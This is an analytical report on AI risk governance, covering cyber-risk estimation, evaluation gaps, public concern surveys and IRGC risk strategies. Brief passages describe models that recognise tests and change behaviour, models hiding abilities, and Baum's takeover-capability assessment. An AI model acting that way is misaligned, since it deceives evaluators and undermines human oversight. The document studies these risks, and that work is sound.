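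In the ransomware example, suppose the developer will accept $10 million of added expected loss. If the model raises attackers' success rate by one percentage point, the safeguards have to stop 80% of the added harm. At two points they have to stop 90%, and at five points 96%. A developer whose safeguards can't do better than 80% would have to hold back any model that raises the success rate by more than one point. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

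All of this depends on knowing how test scores relate to the success of real attacks. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that such relationships are still hard to establish.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate harm and likelihood for nine types of cyberattack. They first estimated the risk without AI from past cases and security data. For hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, they then asked experts how likely attackers would be to complete a given step of an attack if each exercise were the hardest their AI model could solve. The answers form a curve that converts a model's test score into a probability of completing the step. Experts also estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make and the damage from each successful attack. For each value, they gave a best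 guess, a plausible low and high, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from these ranges many times and recalculated the loss each time.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, and their method supports this advice. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to stand in for experts, and one human checked for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the exercises got harder. They therefore agreed least about the most capable models, for which a developer would most need their judgement. *Mapping AI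 Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot on malware creation, also found large disagreements between experts.

The language models' probability estimates were close to the humans'. When estimating quantities, the models often predicted a smaller effect from AI, and they expressed less uncertainty. This lower uncertainty is not evidence of better knowledge, because simulated experts with different biographies still share one model's training. Research on older models gives another reason for caution. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, describes a study by Collier and colleagues in which safety experts found language models' product risk assessments inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic.

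In one small check of the method, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about the baseline, but the check used only one reviewer and did not cover the effect of AI.

### Using orders of magnitude

Wisakanto and colleagues deal with poor data by giving up precise probabilities. Their method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of sequences of events that damage a reactor core. The traditional form typically relies on failure records and well-understood components. AI developers have few such records, and their systems may fail in ways that the analysis leaves out. Wisakanto and colleagues compare an AI system to a control system "whose logic could spontaneously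 rewrite itself during operation".

Assessors place the severity and likelihood of each scenario in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report card for the whole system. According to Murray and colleagues, likelihood is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm.

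When data are poor, bands are better than decimals because they don't imply false precision, but multiplying them also multiplies the uncertainty. If assessors can only place each of the three probabilities within a tenfold range, the lowest and highest possible products differ by a factor of 1,000. The record of assumptions may then be more useful than the final score, because a critic can use it to find the step that looks wrong. The method also produces so many scenarios that Murray and colleagues think choosing among them could overwhelm assessors.

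### Why test results are a poor guide to use

Most of these estimates rely on tests of what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions.

One reason for the gap is that testers may not bring out everything a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will. In that case the test understates the danger. Campos and colleagues want developers to aim for an upper bound on what a model can do, by putting at least as much effort into drawing out a dangerous capability as an attacker would.

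Tests can also overstate what a model will achieve. A hacking exercise has a clear goal and a known solution, while a real attacker may not know which machine matters and may face defenders who respond. Ziosi and colleagues note that real tasks often have vague aims and results that are hard to measure. An assessor can't assume the two errors cancel out, because their sizes are unknown and will differ between models.

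Results also depend on test details that have little to do with the risk. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that the size of the difference can't be predicted from a result in one format. If hacking scores vary as much, a model could score 52% in one set-up and 65% in another, so the choice of set-up would determine whether it crossed a 60% trigger.

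Most tests examine a model by itself, but harm usually also involves people, other software and sometimes other AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues find that few evaluations include representative numbers of human participants. Studies that compare people working with and without a model would give much better evidence of how much it increases attackers' success. But they are slow and expensive, and their results soon go out of date as new models appear.

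Finally, AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The resulting error is worse than ordinary measurement error because repeating the test won't remove it.

### Estimating a risk with no precedent

Unlike cyberattacks, a catastrophic takeover of the world by language models has no precedent. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) lists characteristics that earlier theorists thought an AI system might need for such a takeover, and compares them with what language models had shown.

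Six of the characteristics are capabilities drawn from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: self-improvement of intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. The seventh is having goals that would lead the system to take over and cause a catastrophe. Baum's simple equation defines the risk as the probability that a system could take over, multiplied by the probability that, if it could, it would do so with catastrophic results. Baum considered the theory too uncertain to put numbers into the equation.

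The models of the time fell well short. They showed some ability in all six areas and the most promise in manipulation and economic work, but they were poor at planning, which Baum considered arguably the most important. GPT-4, for example, struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. Baum concluded that the probability of those models being capable of takeover was low, "perhaps very low", but did not rule it out because models might have undiscovered abilities, theorists might be wrong about what a takeover needs, and a model might hide what it can do.

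The evidence on capabilities in Baum's July 2024 article is now badly out of date. Baum discounted hacking because people were using models as tools rather than having them carry out operations by themselves. According to AAP, one AI agent finished ahead of about 95% of the teams at a leading hacking contest in 2025. Wisakanto and colleagues describe systems that operate computers, use other software and work for extended periods, so GPT-4's failure on a word puzzle is no guide to how well current systems plan. The possibility that models hide their abilities also deserves more weight now that some can recognise when they are being tested.

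None of this makes takeover likely. Baum's characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover, and greater capability does not show that a system has dangerous goals. But Baum advised watching for growth in these capabilities and considering more aggressive governance if they grew, which they have. The comparison needs repeating with current systems, and the study's design is simple enough for others to do this fairly easily.

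### Do numbers help?

The main argument for estimating risk in numbers is that evidence can show the estimates to be wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses then barely change, the modellers have to explain why, whereas almost any result is consistent with a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Numerical estimates also let people compare AI with better-studied risks, and they make it easier for two experts to find the exact step on which they disagree.

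The main argument against them is that people forget how weak the inputs were. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and suggest precision that isn't there, particularly when people use it to compare very different risks or to allocate money. In the ransomware example, someone could easily copy the $10 million into a presentation and leave out the range of $1 million to $50 million.

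Estimates of existential risk from AI are an extreme case. Researchers and executives often state a personal probability of catastrophe, known as "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine this number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI models gave an average of 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, while human experts do not converge on a figure. The models' agreement is not necessarily a sign of accuracy, because they learn from much of the same text and may repeat a figure that is common in it. Baum's warning about surveys of experts, that nobody has expert-level knowledge of some subjects, also applies here.

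Numerical estimates are therefore most useful when they can be checked against events. Companies suffer cyberattacks every year, so bad estimates can be identified and improved, although it will be hard to tell how much of any change in attacks is due to AI. There will be no series of AI takeovers to learn from, so for such risks a list of warning signs and a record of the reasoning are probably better than a percentage. Even for cyberattacks, current estimates are better for finding the step where AI helps attackers most than for stating the total loss.

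The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express risk in words, as a matrix or as a probability distribution. Whatever the format, decision-makers need to know how much confidence to put in the result and what it depends on. In the ransomware case, an assessor could report that the model would probably add between $1 million and $50 million a year in expected losses after safeguards. The report could also explain that nearly all of this range comes from expert guesses about how much the model helps attackers, and that a rare, very large attack could make the true figure higher.

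## Finding out people's concerns and deciding who takes part

An estimate of expected losses covers only the harms the assessor thought to include and doesn't show how much people mind each one. IRGC therefore pairs risk assessment with concern assessment and treats both as scientific work. Concern assessment draws mainly on psychology, sociology and other social sciences.

### What a concern assessment involves

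The assessor first finds out what each group thinks about the risk and what responsibility the group already has for dealing with it. IRGC then asks the assessor to consider how people may react, including whether they could organise against a decision, and how institutions and the media influence public concerns. The assessor also checks whether benefits and risks are divided unfairly, because this can lead to conflict, and looks for common errors of judgement, such as people's tendency to overestimate the likelihood of events they have seen in the news.

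IRGC gives little guidance on which method suits which question. Suppose the employer with the hiring tool wants to know what applicants think of it. A survey of several hundred applicants could show how many object to the tool, and interviews with twenty of them could show why. Some may fear mistakes, while others may resent that nobody read what they wrote. A deliberative panel would give a small, varied group evidence about the tool and time to question experts before they make recommendations. Its members might reach different views from those they would have given in a survey.

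The reasons matter because a more accurate tool would satisfy applicants who fear mistakes but not those who want a person to read their application. A similar question arises in medicine. In a March poll, 81% of Americans preferred to have both AI and a human read medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. But respondents may have thought that two readers would catch more errors than one, and interviews could help show which explanation is right.

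Decision-makers consider people's concerns alongside the risk assessment when they judge whether a risk is worth taking. They also weigh economic interests, political considerations and society's values, so a widespread concern does not automatically lead them to reject the risk. It may still reveal a harm that the risk assessment missed, or show that a dispute is mainly about values.

None of the main AI frameworks requires a full concern assessment. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends collecting and considering feedback from people outside the team that built a system. ISO/IEC 23894 and the framework by Campos and colleagues call only for consultation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists surveys and community consultations as ways to gather information about a risk, but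 developers can choose other methods, such as literature reviews.

Consultation is easier to do badly than concern assessment, because an organisation can publish a document, wait for comments and hear mostly from people who have time to write them. A concern assessor has to seek out the people who wouldn't comment, including those who don't know that the system affects them.

### What surveys show

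Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, examined 64 studies of how people perceive the risks of AI built for limited tasks. The studies concentrated on Asia and North America, and on health, consumer behaviour and finance. Familiarity, trust and privacy were key influences on perceptions, and gender and political orientation also mattered. They found little systematic research on how people form these perceptions. Without such research, a risk manager can't easily tell whether a concern will last.

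Some concerns change quickly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity (42% and 45%). By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

In a September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, drew the sample from a probability-based panel, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

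The shares choosing the other answers depended more on the options offered. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports results from February 2026 that include a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. In that poll, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, but 63% still said it was too fast. The "not sure" option therefore seems to have drawn people mainly from the other two answers, though the polls were seven months apart.

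Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% chose the middle answer. Roser found that offering a middle answer reduced the share of positive responses.

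Question wording affects poll results much more when the risks are extreme. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

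These results are compatible, because people can worry about an event they consider unlikely, and they can expect a disaster without wanting to vote on it. But a campaigner could cite the 73% and an AI company the 6%, and both would be quoting a real poll. Those who assess public concerns should therefore ask about a risk in several ways and publish the exact questions.

American concerns also don't represent those of other countries. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A company that sells one model worldwide would need to study concerns in more than one country.

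### Comparing the public with experts

About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that most Americans also expect AI to put their personal information at risk.

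The best comparison with expert opinion comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues' study of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, which aims to reduce the influence of status and misunderstanding. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw what the others had written and could change their answers.

On average, the experts expected the most severe harm over five years from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They had no single shared priority. When each chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27% of experts), concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%).

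The public and the experts both worry about people misusing AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Jobs seem to matter more to the public than to the experts. Inequality and unemployment were not among the experts' five most severe risks or their five most common concerns. The experts still gave this risk an 11% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Losses of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so an economic harm could qualify without any deaths.

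Some of the difference may come from the questions asked. AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritise, while Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each harm would be. Someone might consider a cyberattack worse than unemployment but think the government is better at protecting workers. To find out how far the two groups disagree, researchers would have to ask both about the same risks in the same words.

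The experts judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable, typically rating them 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. For responsibility, they typically rated affected people only 2 or 3, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies 4 or 5. One expert warned that assigning responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". This is a good reason not to make job applicants responsible for fixing a hiring tool, but it doesn't justify excluding them from decisions about it. The study also shows only what experts think about who is vulnerable, and the people concerned might answer differently.

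### How widely to involve people

IRGC's rule is that a wider range of people should take part as a risk becomes harder to understand or more disputed. The table lists the four steps, with examples added for AI.

| Main difficulty | Who takes part | What they do | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the risk is simple | Regulators and industry experts | Apply existing routines | A spam filter that occasionally hides a genuine email |
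| Complexity | Outside scientists join | Learn as much as possible about the risk and ways to reduce it | Faults in software that helps run a power grid |
| Uncertainty | Affected groups join | Decide together on the best way forward | Long-term effects of companion chatbots on teenagers |
| Ambiguity (disagreement about meaning or values) | Civil society joins | Debate the risk and its wider implications | Face recognition in public places |

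More scientists can help trace the causes of a power failure. When evidence about chatbots and teenagers is missing, someone has to decide how much to risk in the meantime, and the families who would be harmed by a mistake have a good claim to take part in that decision. In a dispute about face recognition, people could have perfect data on error rates and still disagree about how much privacy they should give up for security.

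The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can help with spam, power grids, companionship and surveillance. Somebody also has to classify the risk before the rule can determine who takes part. If a developer classifies its chatbot's effects on teenagers as a technical problem, no parents or teenagers will be included who could object. IRGC reduces this danger by involving stakeholders from pre-assessment onwards. An early concern assessment would also help, because it could reveal disagreements about values before anyone treats the matter as purely technical.

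### Who reviews the evidence

Amodio (2025), in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, wants more people to take part in judging the evidence itself. Amodio draws on post-normal science, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed for environmental policy. It applies where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". Amodio thinks AI fits this description and that specialists alone can't ensure the quality of the evidence. An "extended peer community" would also include people with practical experience of a system and people affected by it.

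Members of the public provide data in a survey, but in an extended peer community they can also question how experts collected the data and what the experts left out. For instance, a content moderator may know about kinds of abuse that a safety test doesn't cover. Amodio observes that moderators and the workers who label training data work closely with AI systems but rarely have any authority over them.

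Amodio worries mainly about the technical standards that will put the EU's AI Act into practice. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, lead the writing of these standards. They claim to involve more than 200,000 experts and have set up a group to make their AI work more inclusive. Amodio responds that companies have far more money and staff for drafting proposals, while consumer groups and trade unions often lack the time, expertise and funding to take part on equal terms. Outsiders also have limited access to drafts and meeting records.

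As an alternative, Amodio points to two UNESCO methods. One assesses how ready a country is for AI, using a steering committee from government, business, universities and civil society. The other assesses the ethical impact of a particular system and includes consulting people it may affect. According to Amodio, these methods also cover whether the system should be deployed at all, while a technical standard usually presupposes deployment.

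Amodio's point about unequal resources is convincing, because an open invitation is of little use to a group that can't afford to send anyone. The argument is weaker on what should happen when the extended community disagrees, for example about whether a test is valid. UNESCO's methods show that organisations can design a broader review, but not that these reviews lead to better decisions. Paying smaller groups to attend standards meetings and publishing the drafts would be a modest start, and would not require agreement on the whole theory.

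### A public exercise that changed an AI model

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted online on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a list of principles and trained a model on it.

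About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible. In tests, the model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research.

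This effect on a commercial product is documented but small. Participants voted on statements without meeting one another or questioning experts, so they deliberated much less than a panel would. Anthropic also decided which results to adopt. The exercise covered how a chatbot should behave, but not whether a company should build or release a more powerful one.

### Communicating in both directions

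IRGC defines risk communication to include exchanges between the people who assess a risk and those who manage it, as well as exchanges with the public. It says communication can fail when experts are too technical, answer questions nobody asked or leave out the uncertainty. Communication can also fail when officials treat concerns as irrational, because they may then not fully understand the risk or may provoke opposition to the final decision.

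If the employer with the hiring tool only told applicants that software screens their applications, the communication would be one-way. To make it two-way, the employer could explain the main reasons for a rejection, let applicants challenge those reasons, and look for patterns in the challenges. If many challenges concerned career gaps, the employer would learn something about the tool that its accuracy tests may have missed.

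Whether people trust information also depends on who provides it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A developer's own safety report may therefore persuade few people even when it is accurate. European companies had the same problem with their evidence on genetically modified crops. An independent body might be more persuasive if it can also report bad news.

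### Objections to participation

Some evidence supports the objection that the public knows too little about AI to contribute. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in summer 2026. The researcher Katherine Ognyanova concluded that using AI appears to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

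Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain negative views of AI. Gallup found that familiarity with AI and negative perceptions of it both increased in every age group. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. However, the Rutgers result suggests that familiarity is a poor measure of knowledge, so Gallup's finding doesn't fully answer the objection.

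People can be wrong about facts and still know what matters to them. An employer can use evidence to correct applicants who overestimate how often a hiring tool makes mistakes, but it can't use an error rate to show that they are wrong to want a person to read their application. Deliberative panels help because participants can learn the facts before they give their views. The panels are less useful for measuring what the wider public thinks, because most people won't have had the same briefing.

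Another objection is that participation delays decisions. IRGC accepts that an overly inclusive process can lead to "paralysis by analysis", but leaving people out can also cause projects to fail. Companies that wanted to test hydraulic fracturing for gas in Germany underestimated the importance of involving local communities. The communities mobilised against the pilot projects, and the companies cancelled their plans. By contrast, governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, only two years after scientists had identified the cause of the damage. IRGC attributes the protocol's success to the involvement of industry, scientists and politicians. These were mostly organised interests, however, so the case is weaker evidence of how quickly a government could involve the general public.

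AI developers could reduce delay by separating questions that recur from those that concern only one model. AP-NORC interviewed its 2,140 respondents in five days, so a survey need not delay a release much. A panel takes longer and could not meet for every new model, but its advice on companion chatbots for teenagers could apply to several generations of those chatbots. When a security flaw is urgent, developers should fix it first and consult people afterwards.

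The objection that participation is often for show is the hardest to answer, because an organisation can run a survey, a panel and a public meeting and then do what it had already planned. Amodio's account of standards bodies suggests that participation can be for show even when the invitation is sincere, if companies are the only ones with the resources to do the detailed work. IRGC advises settling the purpose of participation before choosing a method. Purposes range from informing people to sharing the decision with them, and an organisation that wants only feedback should not imply that participants will decide.

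Organisations can make empty participation easier to detect by stating in advance which decisions are still open, publishing what participants recommended and giving reasons for each recommendation they reject. An organisation can reject a recommendation in good faith, since participants may want things that conflict or cost too much. But if an AI company has consulted the public several times and can't name anything it changed as a result, outsiders have good reason to doubt that the consultations influenced its decisions.

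## Matching the strategy to complexity, uncertainty and disagreement

Two risks can have the same expected loss and still need very different handling. Suppose an insurer estimates that icy roads and a new AI model will each cause $10 million of damage a year. The first estimate comes from decades of accident records, and the highway authority can grit the roads and be fairly sure of the effect. The second comes from a few experts' guesses, which could be wrong by a factor of fifty, and some people may object to the model for reasons unrelated to the financial damage. The central idea of *Adaptive and integrative governance on risk and uncertainty* (Klinke and Renn, 2012) is that such differences in knowledge and agreement should determine how society handles a risk.

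### Four kinds of risk problem

A simple risk has obvious causes, good data and little dispute about values. IRGC gives car and plane accidents as examples. Simple risks can still be large. Car accidents kill many people, but it is easy to understand how a seat belt helps.

A risk is complex when many causes interact, as when a fault spreads through an electricity grid, or when the effect comes long after the cause. Experts can normally work out what is happening with enough research. A risk is uncertain when the evidence is too poor to show how likely or how bad the harm is. More research may help, but perhaps not before someone has to decide.

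A risk is ambiguous when people with the same evidence still disagree. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, a later chapter on the IRGC framework, distinguishes two forms. In interpretative ambiguity, people disagree about what the evidence means, for example whether the effect of a low dose of radiation counts as harm. In normative ambiguity, they disagree about what is tolerable. Passive smoking is well understood, for example, but people still argue about how far to restrict it.

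### Acting on the source or on what is exposed

Each kind of risk has a matching strategy. IRGC also distinguishes measures that act on the source of harm from measures that protect what the harm could reach. For example, a town at risk of flooding can dam the river or raise its houses.

| Kind of risk | Acting on the source | Protecting what is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine rules, such as speed limits | Routine rules, such as compulsory seat belts |
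| Complex | Risk-informed decisions: model the causes, then set limits using the best available science | Robustness: safety margins and backup systems |
| Uncertain | Precaution: contain the activity and avoid irreversible steps | Resilience: the ability to keep working and recover after a surprise |
| Ambiguous | Deliberation about whether to run the risk and on what terms | The same deliberation, covering who bears the risk and what protection they should have |

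Engineers make a system robust against threats they broadly understand by building it to withstand more than they expect. Similarly, when regulators limit exposure to a hazard, they normally add a safety factor of 10 to 100 for workers and 100 to 1,000 for the general public. Resilience is the ability to handle threats that nobody has identified. A hospital that can switch to paper records will cope better with a cyberattack, a flood or a faulty software update, even if its managers never imagined that event.

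### A bank's credit-scoring model

A bank that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan faces a mainly complex risk. The model may combine hundreds of details about each applicant, and some details can stand in for others, as when a postcode reveals someone's probable ethnicity. This makes it hard to trace why the model refuses so many people from one group. The risk isn't very uncertain, because the bank has records of many past loans and learns within a few years who repaid. It mainly lacks data on whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it can collect some by making small loans to a random sample of them.

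The matching strategy is to study the model closely and guard against its errors. Statisticians, including some from outside the bank, would compare its mistakes across groups and use the results to set the cut-off. To protect applicants from the remaining mistakes, the bank could tell them what data it used and let staff overturn a refusal.

Statistics can't settle what counts as fair, as an example with invented figures shows. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. The model places 800 people from group A and 400 from group B in a "good" band, where 90% would repay, and the rest in a "poor" band, where 50% would. The bank lends only to the good band. The model seems fair in that each band has the same repayment rate in both groups, but the bank refuses 12% of the people in group A who would repay (100 of 820) and 45% of those in group B (300 of 660).

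People can accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the bank treats group B fairly. The bank can even out the refusals only by using different cut-offs for the two groups, which some would also call unfair, unless it finds better data. This part of the risk is ambiguous, so the bank's statisticians shouldn't settle it alone.

### A general-purpose model with strong cyberattack skills

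A general-purpose model that is very good at hacking poses a mainly uncertain risk. In the earlier ransomware example, the added loss before safeguards could be anywhere from $5 million to $250 million a year because nobody knew how much the model would help attackers. A new model's abilities are also hard to predict. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25% of the problems in a mathematics test where earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected AI to be unable to solve those problems for at least several years.

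The risk is uncertain for now, though researchers may eventually measure it. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* lets experts handle an uncertain risk as a complex one if new knowledge removes the uncertainty. But the necessary studies are slow, and developers may release a stronger model first. There is less ambiguity, since hardly anyone defends ransomware attacks on hospitals. People do disagree about who should have access to the model, because security teams can use the same skills to find and repair flaws.

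Precaution would mean releasing the model in stages. The developer could start with a few vetted security teams, monitor how they use it, and widen access only if nothing goes badly wrong. It should be especially reluctant to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

Resilience matters at least as much here. Hospitals and companies can't know which flaw an attacker will find, but they can keep offline backups, separate their most important systems and practise working without computers. Unlike one developer's caution, these measures also help against attackers who use a competitor's model.

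### Companion chatbots used by minors

Companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, have uncertain long-term effects on teenagers, and whether minors should use them at all is ambiguous. If a study found that a lonely 14-year-old talked to a chatbot for two hours every evening and reported feeling better, one psychologist might see this as comfort and another as dependence. Even if researchers proved that the chatbot did no psychological harm, some parents would still want children to learn friendship from people, while others would see no reason to deny a shy child company.

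One objection to this classification is that better evidence might end the disagreement, and for some people it probably would. A concern assessment could test this by asking parents what finding would change their minds. Those who would accept a good long-term study are mainly worried about missing evidence, while those who can't name a finding probably object because of their values.

*Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* recommends deliberation whenever ambiguity is high, whether uncertainty is high or low. Parents, teenagers and other members of the public would then help decide whether and on what terms minors may use these chatbots. Without waiting for the debate to finish, developers could limit minors' daily use and program the chatbots to direct a child in danger to human help. Schools and families could make teenagers less vulnerable by making sure they have people to turn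 to.

### Treating a dispute as a technical problem

Suppose the developer of a companion chatbot treats every objection to it as a technical problem. It reduces harmful replies from 20 to 1 in every 10,000 and publishes the result. Parents who feared that the chatbot would encourage self-harm have some reason to feel reassured. Parents who object to artificial friends still have no answer, and the developer may conclude that they are irrational. If the developer will consider only arguments about safety data, these parents have an incentive to attack the data. Both sides may then spend years arguing about statistics that would change neither side's view.

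The dispute over genetically modified crops was of this kind. In surveys, people associated the crops with high risk largely for social and moral reasons. Many doubted that countries with plenty of food needed them, and they worried about industrial farming and losing control over what they ate. Safety tests could not address those objections. For such cases, *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* advises returning to the framing and asking whether people are arguing about risk or about how they want to live. With "smart cities", for example, some critics may accept that the network is reliable and still object to technology that steers people's choices.

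IRGC also warns against processes that are too inclusive for a trivial risk. If a chatbot's age check fails because of a software bug, engineers should simply fix the bug.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The credit-scoring example covered one bank, but some of the worst harms spread between organisations. In risk research, a systemic risk is the possible breakdown of a whole system, typically one that society depends on, such as the power supply or the health service. IRGC attributes such risks to close connections between parts, major uncertainties and ambiguities, and effects out of proportion to their causes. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that causes an internet outage, which then causes more power cuts.

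Credit scoring could become a systemic risk in this sense. If most banks used the same model and it led them to refuse credit to more small firms during a recession, some of those firms would fail as a result. When the banks retrained the model on recent data, it would rate small firms as even riskier, and the banks would refuse more of them. Kolt and colleagues describe a similar loop in housing, where algorithms that predict prices can influence real prices, which then influence the next predictions.

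The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, covering only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and use it.

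*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) adopts the Act's definition of systemic risk and notes that in finance the term typically refers instead to the collapse of an entire financial system. The review drew on 86 documents to derive 13 categories of systemic risk, including loss of control, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. It found that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. The review records what researchers have written and does not assess how plausible each risk is.

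The two meanings overlap only partly. The credit-scoring loop would fall outside the Act's definition even if it made the banks fail, because the model isn't general-purpose. A general-purpose model that spread discrimination throughout society could pose a systemic risk under the Act without causing any system to break down. A model with strong hacking capabilities could pose a systemic risk in both senses if attackers used it against connected infrastructure.

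Kolt and colleagues criticise the Act's definition for largely ignoring harms that are unpredictable or that cascade from one system to another. This criticism is too harsh on cascades, because they quote only part of the definition and omit the words about spreading along the value chain. A recital in the Act also mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Their criticism is stronger on unpredictability, because the definition refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and so poorly fits harms that nobody foresees.

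### What complexity researchers propose

Kolt and colleagues treat AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts themselves. Their notion of complexity is broader than IRGC's, which covers problems that experts can normally resolve. Theirs also includes surprises that experts may not discover in time, however much work they do.

They first want governments to be able to act early and on a large scale. Closing a border may stop a disease when there are ten known cases but achieves little once the disease is widespread, even though officials know much more about it by then. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. Scale matters because inspectors can't check every copy of a faulty share-trading program that thousands of firms use. Kolt and colleagues accept that automated oversight may be necessary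 despite its shortcomings. For example, an AI overseer built on the same underlying model as the program it checks may have the same flaw.

They also want rules that respond to change, and prefer broad standards to detailed rules for every contingency. They note that the AI Act doesn't specify what information would lead the EU to add a system to its high-risk list or remove one, and argue that this flexibility has advantages. But the flexibility also makes it hard for companies to predict what the regulator will do, and for critics to show that the regulator ignored a warning.

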